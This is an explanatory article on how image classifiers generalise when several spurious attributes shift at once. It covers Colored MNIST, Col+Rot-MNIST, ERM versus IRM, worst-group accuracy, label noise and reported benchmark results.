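# How machine-learning models generalise when several spurious attributes shift at once

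## Spurious attributes and the ways their distribution can change

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. Developers train it on labelled images, and its accuracy on new images depends on how closely they resemble the training images. A difference between the distributions of the training and test data is called a distribution shift. Often the difference is in something that has no bearing on the correct label, such as the background behind an animal or the hospital that produced a scan, and often several such things change together. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a self-driving car in a place with different driving etiquette, unfamiliar surroundings and different weather. They add that most earlier evaluations tested models under only one shift.

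### Core features, spurious attributes and shortcuts

Take a classifier of handwritten digits. Each image shows a digit from 0 to 9, in red or green ink, turned by some angle. The shape of the strokes should determine the label, so shape is the core feature. Colour and rotation are spurious attributes: they alter the pixels without determining which digit it is, although either may correlate with the label in the training data. (A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the example only works for moderate angles.)

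*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines the shift formally by splitting the input x into a core part xᶜ and a spurious part xˢ. The distribution of xᶜ given the label y is the same in training and test, but the distribution of xˢ given y differs. With coloured digits, for example, the 3s have the same distribution of shapes in both sets but a different distribution of colours. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) uses a causal definition, in which the core features cause the label, the attributes do not, and p(y | xᶜ) stays fixed. The two definitions agree while the proportion of each digit stays the same, but they can disagree if, say, 7s become more common.

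Whether an attribute is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to name the ink colour, colour would be the core feature and shape the nuisance. Swapping the roles can also change how hard the problem is. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, a large DeepMind comparison of training methods, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found this on dSprites, an artificial dataset of simple coloured shapes. Every method they tried generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when colour was the label, but not every method generalised perfectly when shape was the label and colour the nuisance.

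A spurious correlation is a property of data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses "shortcut" only for cases where a trained model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey also divides spurious correlations by origin into two kinds, either of which can become a shortcut. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds appear mostly in front of water. Others come from how someone collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature.

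Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Its usual form is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the classifier f with the smallest average loss on the n training examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here ℓ is a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers. The formula uses only images and labels, so a correct answer based on colour lowers the loss as much as one based on shape. If colour is easier to learn than shape, or predicts the training labels with less noise, ERM tends to produce a model that relies on colour.

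### Measuring accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. The natural baseline is chance accuracy, the accuracy of random guessing. With C equally frequent classes, chance accuracy is 1/C, which is 10% for ten digits and 50% for two classes.

A model can have high average accuracy and still get every image of a rare kind wrong. Researchers therefore divide the data into groups, where a group is all examples that share the same label and the same attribute values, such as all red 3s turned by 30°. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of twelve datasets, gives the group sizes for Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The largest group holds 3,498 of the 4,795 training images and the smallest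 holds 56. On data with that mix, a classifier that got every image in the smallest group wrong and every other image right would have an average accuracy of 98.8% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Worst-group performance also limits how badly a model can do when the mix of groups changes. The loss on any mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its groups, so it cannot exceed the loss on the worst group. Yang and colleagues can therefore treat doing well under the least favourable mixture as equivalent to doing well on the worst group. This guarantee is harder to check with more attributes, because the number of groups multiplies. For example, ten digits in two colours and three rotations make 60 groups.

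An environment, or domain, is a subset of the data with its own attribute distribution, for example all digits from one scanner. Two environments may contain the same groups in different proportions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, represents the training data as a mixture of environments, P_train = Σ q_d · P_d, where q_d is the share of environment d. The test data are another mixture with different shares. The problem is called domain generalisation if the test environments are absent from training, and subpopulation shift if they are all present but in different proportions.

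### What can change

Wiles and colleagues describe images as the output of a process with two steps. First comes a combination of attribute values, one of which is the label. Then comes an image with those values. Write y for the label and a₁, …, a_K for the other attributes. The joint distribution is then

p(x, y, a₁, …, a_K) = p(y, a₁, …, a_K) · p(x | y, a₁, …, a_K)

The framework assumes that the second factor, how images look given their attributes, is the same in training and test. Green 3s at 30°, for example, vary in appearance in the same way in both, and only the frequency of each combination of attributes can shift. This is a strong assumption when the list of attributes is short. A new camera that blurs every image would violate it, unless blur is on the list. Wiles and colleagues allow for an extremely large set of attributes, so the assumption can hold in principle, but an experimenter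 can control only the few attributes that someone has recorded.

With a single spurious attribute a, the frequencies split into two parts:

p(y, a) = p(y | a) · p(a)

The joint distribution of a label and a spurious attribute has two parts, which are how common each attribute value is and how the labels are distributed within each value. Suppose the task is to separate low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), and colour is the spurious attribute. In training, half the images are red, 90% of the red images show low digits, and 90% of the green images show high digits. A shift can change the proportion of red images, the proportions of low and high digits within each colour, or both.

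- If p(a) changes and 80% of the test images are red, the link between colour and label is intact. A classifier that went by colour alone would still be right 90% of the time. The share of low digits does move, from 50% to 74%, because most red digits are low.
- If p(y | a) changes and only 10% of the red images are low, and 10% of the green ones high, both colours and both classes are as common as before. The correlation, however, now points the other way.
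- If both parts change, the test set has a new balance of colours and a new link between colour and label.

The side effect in the first case disappears when the attribute is already independent of the label. If every digit has the same distribution of rotations, then p(y | a) is just p(y), and new angles do not change the class frequencies.

### Three elementary shifts

Wiles and colleagues build their experiments from three basic shifts. They assume that every combination of attribute values is equally common in the test set, and define each shift by how the training data differ from this uniform distribution.

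| Elementary shift | Training data | Digit example | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The attribute and the label correlate | Most low digits are red | Correlation shift |
| Low-data drift | p_train(a = v) is far below p_test(a = v) for some value v | Few digits turned by 60° | Independent shift, if the value is equally rare in every class |
| Unseen data shift | p_train(a = v) = 0, while p_test(a = v) > 0 | No digits turned by 60° | Independent shift |

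A correlation shift is a change between training and test in how strongly a spurious attribute correlates with the label. An independent shift is a change in the distribution of an attribute that is unrelated to the label, including the appearance of values that never occur in training. In the decomposition above, spurious correlation concerns p(y | a), while low-data drift and unseen values concern p(a). Wiles and colleagues argue that combinations of these changes describe every possible shift for one label and one attribute.

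Their definition of unseen data shift also requires the training data to contain more than one value of the attribute. A model trained only on upright digits has no examples from which to learn that rotation is irrelevant. If the training data also includes digits rotated by 30°, the model has some such examples, and it is reasonable to ask whether what it learned extends to 60°.

The mapping in the table is less exact for low-data drift. In Jeon and colleagues' example, red shapes are rare, and some shapes are more common than others among the few red ones. Colour therefore carries some information about shape, so the example also contains a weak correlation shift.

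With the uniform test set, a training correlation disappears at test time but never reverses. A reversed correlation, where the attribute matches the wrong label more often than chance, is a larger change of the same type and needs a differently built test set. Colored MNIST, a two-colour version of the standard MNIST digits, includes such a test set.

Papers use different names for these shifts. Kaur and colleagues call the arrival of new attribute values "diversity shift". Yang and colleagues use "attribute imbalance" for what Wiles and colleagues call "low-data drift", and "attribute generalisation" for "unseen data shift". Yang and colleagues also add a fourth basic type, class imbalance, which is a change in the frequency of the labels.

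### Shifts in several attributes

A combined shift, also called a multi-attribute or concurrent shift, is a shift in two or more spurious attributes at once. A single attribute can shift in more than one way, but that alone is not a combined shift. For example, Yang and colleagues assign more than one basic type of shift to six of their twelve datasets, including Waterbirds, where background is the only spurious attribute.

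Going from one attribute to several adds possibilities that the two-variable formula does not contain. Colour and rotation may correlate with each other. They may also predict the label only jointly: if low digits are either red and upright or green and tilted, and high digits are the reverse, then neither colour nor angle alone says anything about the label, but the pair determines it. Yang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the attributes are independent of one another, both overall and given the label and core features. Under that assumption the ideal prediction p(y | x) contains one separate factor for each attribute,

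p(aᵢ | y, x_core) / p(aᵢ | x_core)

and the factors multiply. An attribute that is unrelated to the label has a factor of exactly 1 and drops out. This describes an ideal classifier that knows all the probabilities, though. A trained network can still misread strokes at an angle that it never met in training, even when angle has no connection with the label.

The term "combined shift" covers two different situations. In a same-kind combined shift, several attributes undergo the same kind of change. For example, low digits might be mostly red and mostly upright in training, with both correlations reversed in the test set. A model may use colour, rotation or a blend of the two as a shortcut, but in the test set both usually predict the wrong label.

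In a mixed-kind combined shift, the attributes change in different ways. For example, the colour correlation might reverse while rotation, which was never related to the label, takes an angle absent from training. Rotation cannot serve as a shortcut here, but it can make the shape harder to recognise, and the model needs the shape to outweigh the misleading colour. Because the second attribute causes errors in a different way, there is no reason to expect results to carry over between this kind of shift and one in which the attributes change in the same way.

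Not all definitions in the literature cover both mixed types of shift and a single type across several attributes. Jeon and colleagues define a concurrent shift as a set of two or more distinct elementary shifts. Their three elementary shifts give four such sets, none of which is a pair of spurious correlations. They left such pairs out on the grounds that earlier work had already covered a single type of shift across several attributes. In the training set of one of their dSprites examples, each shape is paired with one object colour (red squares, yellow ellipses, blue hearts) and the backgrounds are all orange or green. The test set breaks the pairing and adds purple backgrounds.

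Kaur and colleagues define a multi-attribute shift more widely, as any change in p(a₁, …, a_K | y) that leaves p(y | xᶜ) unchanged. A shift in one attribute is the special case K = 1. Both the same-kind and the mixed-kind example fit this definition, but the image experiments in their paper, including those on a dataset of coloured and rotated digits, are all mixed-kind.

### Satellite images across years and regions

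FMoW-WILDS, a dataset in the benchmark by Koh and colleagues, contains a naturally occurring combined shift. The task is to classify satellite images into 62 categories of building or land use. Each environment combines a year with one of five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe or Oceania). *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how accuracy on familiar data relates to accuracy on shifted data, reports a split of 76,863 training images from 2002 to 2013 and 22,108 test images from 2016 to 2018.

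The test images come from years that are new to the model. All the regions appear in training, but with far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. Koh and colleagues score a model by its accuracy in the region where it does worst, so that the score reflects both changes. In their illustration, accuracy is 55.3% on test images from the Americas and 32.8% on those from Africa. These figures compare regions, and measuring the effect of time would also require each region's accuracy on images from the training years.

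Researchers also classify the region attribute differently. Jeon and colleagues describe the dataset as a mixture of unseen values and low-data drift across time and region. Kaur and colleagues agree that time is unrelated to the label, but they count region as correlated with it, because ease of data collection has left some land uses over-represented in certain regions. They infer this from how the images were gathered and do not report a measured correlation. Both descriptions may well be right, because a region can have both few images and an unusual mix of land uses. Scarcity alone does not explain the ranking of regions, because models in the experiments of *Accuracy on the Line* generally performed worst on Africa, although Oceania had fewer training images.

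## Why accuracy can fall below chance

Colored MNIST has one spurious attribute, colour, and its designers chose exactly how often colour agrees with the label. This makes it possible to calculate what a model that relies on colour should score. The same calculation isn't possible for the satellite images, because nobody set the strength of the link between region and land use. In Colored MNIST's test set the correlation between colour and label reverses, and ordinary training produces a classifier that does much worse than random guessing.

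### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built the dataset from the greyscale digits of MNIST. The task has two classes, low digits (0 to 4) and high digits (5 to 9). For each image they did the following:

1. They assigned a preliminary label, low or high, according to the digit.
2. They switched that label to the other class with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
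3. They chose the colour that goes with the final label, red for high and green for low.
4. They switched the colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

Colour therefore agrees with the final label for 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but for only 10% of the test images. Most red digits are labelled "high" in training but "low" in the test set.

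Step 2 adds label noise by giving a quarter of the images the wrong label, in both the training and test sets. The shape of a digit doesn't reveal whether its label is wrong, so a classifier that recognised every digit perfectly and ignored colour would be right 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is assigned afterwards, based on the final label, so it carries information about the noise that shape lacks. For example, a 3 mislabelled "high" is probably red in training.

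A classifier that used only colour would score 80% and 90% in the two training environments, or 85% on average, since they are equally large. In the test environment it would score 10%.

### Why colour outweighs shape in training

Colour and shape are independent once the final label is known, so multiplying their rates of agreement gives the share of images of each kind:

| Which cue matches the final label | Training images | Test images |
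|---|---|---|
| Both colour and shape | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Only colour | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Only shape | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

Colour and shape indicate different labels in 32.5% of the training images. Colour is correct in about two thirds of these (21.25% of all training images), so a classifier has higher training accuracy if it follows colour when the two conflict. In the test set they conflict in 70% of the images, and shape is correct in 96% of those.

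Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that extends to more cues. The odds of a label are its probability divided by the probability of the other label. When the cues are independent given the label,

P(high | shape, colour) / P(low | shape, colour) = [P(shape | high) / P(shape | low)] · [P(colour | high) / P(colour | low)] · [P(high) / P(low)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The last factor contributes nothing if the classes are equally frequent, which is nearly true here. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves the corresponding rule for combining two predictors: add their log-odds and subtract the log-odds of the class frequencies. For Colored MNIST the contributions are

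- colour: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73
- shape: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

Each cue's log-odds count towards the label it points to. A red digit with the shape of a 3 has log-odds of 1.73 − 1.10 = 0.63 in favour of "high", a probability of about 65%. If it were green, both cues would favour "low", with total log-odds of 2.83 and a probability of 94%. Shape changes how confident the best training rule is, but the answer always follows colour. The rule therefore scores 85% in training and 10% in the test set, the same as a rule that ignores shape.

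Pooling the two training environments does not cause this. Colour contributes ln 4 = 1.39 in the 80% environment and ln 9 = 2.20 in the 90% environment, and both exceed 1.10. Giving more weight to the environment with the higher loss would not help, because colour is the better predictor in both.

In the test environment colour contributes −2.20, so the most likely label for the same picture can change. A red digit with the shape of an 8 is "high" with probability 94% in training and 25% in the test set, although the probability of the label given shape alone stays the same. In *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024) call a change in p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, concept shift. They distinguish it from covariate shift, a change in how often each kind of input occurs. They prove that concept shift limits how closely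 any single predictor can match the label probabilities across environments.

Networks do behave this way when the two cues are their only input. One experiment in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* used two binary inputs in place of images. The first input agreed with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The second agreed 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. A small network trained by ERM had a test accuracy of 9.9%, almost exactly the 10% that the second input alone would give.

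### Whether label noise is necessary

The derivation depends on the label noise. If the designers had switched fewer than 15% of the labels, shape would have predicted the training labels better than colour, and the most accurate rule on the training data would have followed shape whenever the two disagreed. With no noise, a model that could recognise every digit would gain nothing from colour.

Real networks can still rely on a spurious attribute in that situation. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks in which the core feature determines the label perfectly. In one task, they again separated low digits from high ones, but without label noise. They converted each image into a list of numbers long enough for a linear classifier to separate the classes, then added one number to represent a background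 colour. In the test set, this added number always corresponded to the wrong label. They then fitted the linear classifier with the widest margin between the classes. Its test accuracy fell as the correlation between the added number and the label in training increased.

Nagarajan and colleagues trace the failure to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that a spurious correlation introduces into the training data. They show that in easy tasks of this type, linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious attribute if neither skew is present. The log-odds calculation is therefore enough to explain Colored MNIST, but not every case in which a model learns a shortcut.

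### How much reliance on colour is enough

A trained network need not follow colour on every image. Let m be the share of decisions that follow colour, p the rate at which colour agrees with the label in the test set, and s the accuracy of decisions based on shape. Then

accuracy = m · p + (1 − m) · s

This arithmetic is illustrative and does not model how a network works. It assumes that whether a decision follows colour is independent of which cue is right on that image. A real network might instead switch to shape mainly for the clearest digits.

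With p = 0.10 and s = 0.75, accuracy is 0.75 − 0.65m, which drops below 50% once m exceeds 0.25 / 0.65, or about 0.385. A classifier can base most of its decisions on shape and still do worse than chance, because the decisions that follow colour are right only 10% of the time. A second shift can change several terms at once. Unfamiliar rotations, for instance, might lower s and raise m.

With more classes, m must be higher for accuracy to fall below chance. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) describes a version with five classes (either the five even digits or the five odd ones) and five colours. The label again matches the digit 75% of the time, and colour agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Colour is as misleading as before, but chance accuracy is now only 20%, so by the same formula accuracy falls below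 chance only if m exceeds 0.55 / 0.65, or about 0.85.

### Removed and reversed correlations

How far accuracy can fall depends on p. If the test set merely removes the correlation, every colour is equally common in every class and p = 1/C. A classifier that uses only colour then scores at chance. One that also uses shape scores higher, provided its shape-based decisions are better than chance. With two classes, accuracy is 0.75 − 0.25m, which never falls below 50%. A reversed correlation has p < 1/C, and only then can reliance on colour push average accuracy below chance. If colour never agrees with the label, a classifier that uses only colour scores zero.

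| Test set (two classes) | Colour agrees with label | Colour alone | Half colour, half shape | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 85% | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| Correlation removed | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Correlation reversed, as in Colored MNIST | 10% | 10% | 42.5% | 75% |
| Correlation fully reversed | 0% | 0% | 37.5% | 75% |

Worst-group accuracy does not follow this pattern. A classifier that uses only colour gets every green image labelled "high" wrong, whether such images make up a twentieth of the test set or nearly half of it. Its worst-group accuracy is zero whether the correlation is removed, reversed or unchanged, as long as the test set contains at least one group whose colour predicts the wrong label. A worst-group accuracy near zero is therefore not evidence that the correlation reversed.

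An average accuracy well below chance shows that the model is systematically using a misleading cue rather than guessing. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reports 10,000 test images for this task. With that many images, random guessing would differ from 50% by more than one percentage point in only about one run in twenty. A score of 17% therefore means that the model's answers are strongly but negatively correlated with the labels. Reversing every answer would give 83%, which is higher than a model could score by recognising every shape perfectly.

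Colour stays informative in the test set for the same reason. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports 89.9% accuracy on Colored MNIST for a network trained on labelled test-domain data. Such a network can learn that red now indicates "low". Without those labels, a model has no direct way to detect that the colours now indicate different classes.

A model can score above chance even when it relies heavily on a shortcut. For example, a model that followed colour in 30% of its decisions would score 55.5% on Colored MNIST. When several attributes shift at once, a low score is also not enough to identify which cue was misleading.

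### The original results

Arjovsky and colleagues compared ERM with their own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). They trained multilayer perceptrons, which are fully connected networks. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the inputs were 14 × 14 pixel images with two colour channels.

IRM uses the fact that the strength of the colour correlation differs between the training environments. It looks for a representation of the input on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment at once. The practical version minimises

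Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w · Φ)‖² at w = 1 ]

Here Φ is the network's output, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and w is a multiplier fixed at 1. The second term is large if scaling the outputs up or down would lower the loss in some environment, and λ sets the term's weight. Suppose a network used only colour and gave every image the pooled log-odds of 1.73. The right value is 2.20 in one environment and 1.39 in the other, so larger outputs would lower the loss in the first, smaller outputs would lower it in the second, and the network would be penalised. A network that used only shape could avoid the penalty, because the right log-odds for shape are 1.10 in both environments.

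The accuracies below are means over ten runs, with standard deviations where the paper measured them.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Best possible model that ignores colour (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing (calculated) | 50% | 50% |

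Arjovsky and colleagues describe the ERM result as "below-chance" and attribute it to the model classifying mainly by colour. The greyscale control, which removes colour, supports this. The same kind of training reaches 73.0% on the greyscale test digits, so the digits themselves are not the difficulty. If s is 0.75, the mixture formula implies that about 89% of ERM's decisions follow colour.

ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% is also higher than the 85% that the best possible rule would achieve on new images from the same environments. The network probably memorised some training images, including their noisy labels.

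IRM loses only four points between training and test, which suggests that colour has little influence on it. Solving the mixture formula with its two scores gives m of about 0.05 and s of about 0.70. On this rough estimate, most of the gap between IRM and the 75% ceiling comes from poorer recognition of shapes rather than remaining use of colour. However, Arjovsky and colleagues found that the model was not perfectly invariant, particularly where its outputs were most extreme, and suspected that this range contained too few examples.

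Each method's score varies between papers, which also differ in how they train and tune their models. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports 27.9% for ERM and 69.7% for IRM on the same task. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original settings came from a random search over 50 trials.

Harder test environments than the 10% one are possible. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) estimated the highest error a classifier could make if the way digits are coloured could change freely. The worst-case error was about 95% for ERM and 65% for IRM, compared with 25% for a greyscale classifier. Their IRM model would therefore also fall below chance under a bad enough colour assignment, which the usual test score does not show.

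### Better training accuracy and worse test accuracy

ERM was 17 points more accurate than IRM in the training environments but 50 points less accurate in the test environment. The mixture formula shows how this can happen. Accuracy on new images from the training environments is 0.75 + 0.10m and test accuracy is 0.75 − 0.65m, so for every point that relying on colour adds in the training environments, it removes 6.5 points after the reversal. Without label noise, s could reach 1, and the two accuracies would be 1 − 0.15m and 1 − 0.90m. Relying on colour would then lower both, and the model with higher accuracy in the training environments would also have higher test accuracy.

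*Accuracy on the Line* found that, on many datasets, models that do better on familiar data usually do better on shifted data too. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that label noise can reverse this relationship. They trained three-layer networks of widths from 16 to 2,048 on a variant of Colored MNIST until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. With little label noise, accuracy on the training distribution and on the shifted test set rose together, but with more noise, the networks that did better on the training distribution did worse on the shifted test set.

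Sanyal and colleagues' variant differs from the original in ways that affect the explanation. The test labels are clean, and they give the share of training images with matching colour and label as 35% in one environment and 70% in the other. If those figures are rates of agreement, colour is right only 52.5% of the time on average and barely predicts the label, so the log-odds argument would not explain the result. They attribute it to memorisation. The core feature cannot account for a wrong label, so a model that fits one has to use other features of the input, and a shift in those features reduces its accuracy more.

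They repeated the test on satellite images, using a version of the FMoW data with five labels. For 90% of the training images the region matched the label according to a fixed pairing, and they added label noise with probability 0.5. The test images came from the original dataset, without the pairing. Across about 400 models, the results depended on the noise, the fit and the pairing:

- With label noise and a perfect fit to the training labels, the two accuracies were inversely related.
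- With a perfect fit but no label noise, they rose together.
- With label noise but an imperfect fit, for example because training stopped early, they still rose together, though less closely.
- With label noise but no pairing of region and label, there was almost no relation.

A spurious correlation alone therefore did not produce the inverse relation in these experiments. The label noise was also extreme, and the results do not show how much a more ordinary rate of labelling errors would matter on satellite images.

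Sanyal and colleagues support the explanation with a theorem about linear classifiers. Suppose that a classifier gives weight to k nuisance features, meaning features that are irrelevant to the label, and that a random shift moves those features, on average against the classifier's weights. Under some further conditions, the probability that an input on the positive side ends up on the wrong side is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with

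Γ = k · (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of the nuisance weights, γ measures how directly the shift opposes them, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the classifier's highest score on any input before the shift. The bound rises with the number of nuisance features in use. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, label noise increased the number of nuisance features in use, and this number grew faster on larger datasets. More training data then raised accuracy on the original distribution but lowered it on the shifted one.

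The direction of the shift matters a good deal. In their simulations, Sanyal and colleagues computed it from the trained classifier's weights so that it opposed them. When they turned the shift away from that direction, the inverse relation weakened and gradually became the usual positive one.

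## The colour-and-rotation experiment and its companions

Colored MNIST changes one attribute between training and test, and Kaur and colleagues added a second to make Col+Rot-MNIST. According to PyWhy's *Demo for DoWhy Causal Prediction on MNIST*, a tutorial from the open-source project that distributes their data, research on domain generalisation had mostly used datasets with one kind of shift in one attribute. Rotated MNIST introduces new angles, and Colored MNIST changes the link between colour and label. Col+Rot-MNIST does both, so it has a mixed-kind combined shift. Kaur and colleagues also made combined versions of two photographic datasets, small NORB (toys) and Waterbirds.

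### The construction of Col+Rot-MNIST

The task, taken from Colored MNIST, is to separate low digits from high ones when 25% of the labels are wrong. Each environment has one rotation angle and one rate at which colour agrees with the label.

| Environment | Rotation | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 15° | 90% |
| Training 2 | 60° | 80% |
| Test | 90° | 10% |

All the digits in an environment have the same angle, so the angle carries no information about the label. Colour is correlated with the label, but the correlation reverses in the test set. Dong and colleagues consider covariate shift to be "not prominent" in Colored MNIST. Col+Rot-MNIST adds a large covariate shift, because no training digit lies at 90°.

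Kaur and colleagues compare this dataset with two single-attribute versions. One has the same colour agreement rates but no rotation, and the other has the same three angles but no colour correlation. According to the documentation for the released data, PyWhy's *dowhy.causal_prediction.datasets package*, the images are 14 × 14 pixels, with two colour channels in the colour-only and combined versions and one greyscale channel in the rotation-only version. The code for the combined version rotates each digit before colouring it. All three versions have the same label noise, so a model that recognised shape perfectly would again score 75%.

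The second training angle is worth checking before repeating the experiment. The documentation labels that environment "+80%, 16" in the combined dataset, but the tutorial, the paper and the rotation-only dataset all give the angle as 60°. The 16 is probably a typo in the label. If the code did use 16°, the two training angles would be almost identical and the step to 90° would be much larger.

### A link between angle and colour

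Each environment has its own angle and its own agreement rate, so colour predicts the label more reliably at 15° than at 60°. This means the two attributes are not independent given the label, although Yang and colleagues' formula for several attributes requires them to be. This makes little difference for ERM, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does at both angles.

The link could matter more for IRM. Its penalty works against colour in Colored MNIST because nothing in an image shows which training environment it came from, so no single level of confidence in colour is right for both. In Col+Rot-MNIST, the angle identifies the environment. A network could give colour log-odds of 2.20 for digits at 15° and 1.39 for digits at 60°. Its confidence would then be right in both environments, so the penalty would be zero even though the network relied entirely on colour.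 It would also have a lower loss than a network that used only shape. The accuracy figures can't show whether the trained networks found this solution.

### Results on the digits

Kaur and colleagues trained a two-layer perceptron, a small fully connected network, with ERM and with 14 methods intended to generalise better. For each method they tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and repeated the procedure with three random seeds. They chose the hyperparameters with data from the test distribution, which makes the baselines look better than they would in practice.

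The table below includes five of the 14 methods, one of which is IRM, described above. IB-ERM and IB-IRM add an information bottleneck to ERM and IRM respectively. This penalty limits how much information about the input the network's internal representation keeps. DANN trains a second network to predict the environment from the main network's representation, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

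| Method | Colour only | Rotation only | Colour and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IB-ERM | 27.8% | 62.1% | 41.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| IB-IRM | 49.9% | 61.4% | 49.3% |
| DANN | 20.7% | 61.9% | 32.0% |
| Mixup | 25.1% | 61.4% | 21.1% |
| Random guessing (calculated) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect recognition of shape (calculated) | 75% | 75% | 75% |

On the combined task, all 15 baselines score below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The colour reversal is the likely reason. An unfamiliar angle makes shapes harder to recognise but doesn't point to the wrong class, and all six methods in the table score above 61% on the rotation-only version. Those scores lie within one point of each other, so the choice of method hardly affected how well the networks coped with a new angle. The colour-only scores vary much more, from 20.7% to 50.0%.

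IB-IRM has the highest combined score in the table, but it may not have learned anything useful. A network that gives the same answer for every image scores about 50% on each version. IRM and IB-IRM are within 0.1 points of that on colour alone, and IB-IRM is within a point of it on the combined task. A network that followed colour for 38% of its decisions and shape for the rest would also score about 50%, but it would be a strange coincidence if both methods produced that mixture. Choosing hyperparameters with test data makes it more plausible that the networks ignore the image, because this favours a network that does so over one that follows colour and scores 25%.

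The baselines may also be poorly tuned. Arjovsky and colleagues reached 66.9% with IRM on Colored MNIST, 17 points more than Kaur and colleagues' figure for colour alone. IRM can evidently do better than guessing on that task with suitable settings, which the search over 20 settings did not find. Tuning therefore partly explains why every baseline fell below 50%, and a longer search might raise some of their scores.

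### Is the combined task always the hardest?

Kaur and colleagues write that the combined shift is harder than the single shifts for all algorithms. In their own table for the digits, this is true of 11 of the 15 baselines. The exceptions are IB-ERM, DANN, C-MMD and CDANN, which all score higher on the combined task than on colour alone. (C-MMD makes the representations of each class similar across environments by minimising a statistical distance between them. CDANN does this with a second network, like DANN, but within each class.)

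Most of the exceptions are uncertain. C-MMD and CDANN both score 32.2% on the combined task, with a standard error of 7.0 points, which for three seeds means a standard deviation of about 12 points between runs. Hypothetical scores of 25.2%, 25.2% and 46.2% would give exactly this mean and standard error, so one unusual run could turn a result as low as ERM's into an apparent improvement. It is also odd that two different methods have the same mean and standard error to one decimal place. That could be a coincidence or a copying error, but either way the two entries shouldn't count for much as separate evidence.

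IB-ERM's rise from 27.8% to 41.2% is harder to dismiss. But on a reversed test set, a score below 50% can rise either because a network uses shape better or because it follows colour less consistently. A network that follows colour for every image scores 10%. If the unfamiliar angle made half of its answers random, it would score 30% without recognising any more digits, because random answers are right half the time. A breakdown by group would help to separate the two explanations. If the gain came from shape, accuracy would rise where colour is misleading without falling much where colour is right.

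The more cautious claim in the paper's abstract is that the accuracy of existing methods "falls even further" on the combined datasets. This is true of ERM on all three datasets and of most of the other methods on the digits. However, those methods shared a network and training data, so their results are not 11 independent confirmations.

Scores on the colour-only task also vary a lot between papers. *Moment Alignment* (2025), a paper on domain generalisation, reports 10.1% for ERM on Colored MNIST with hyperparameters chosen on training environments only. PyWhy's tutorial reports 21.4% for a single run of five passes through the data, without a hyperparameter search. Kaur and colleagues report 30.9%. These scores span about 21 points, while adding rotation lowers Kaur and colleagues' ERM score by 5.7 points. Comparing a colour-only score from one paper with a combined score from another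 therefore wouldn't show the effect of adding rotation.

### Why new angles cost so much here

On the standard version of Rotated MNIST, new angles are hardly a problem. That dataset has six environments, at 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°. Researchers hold out one angle, train on the other five and test on the one they held out. *Moment Alignment* reports these accuracies for ERM:

| Held-out angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
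|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM accuracy | 95.3% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 96.1% |

The average accuracy is 97.8%. The four middle angles lie between training angles, while 0° and 75° lie 15° outside the training range. The error rate at 0° and 75° is nearly four times as high as at the middle angles, but still under 5%.

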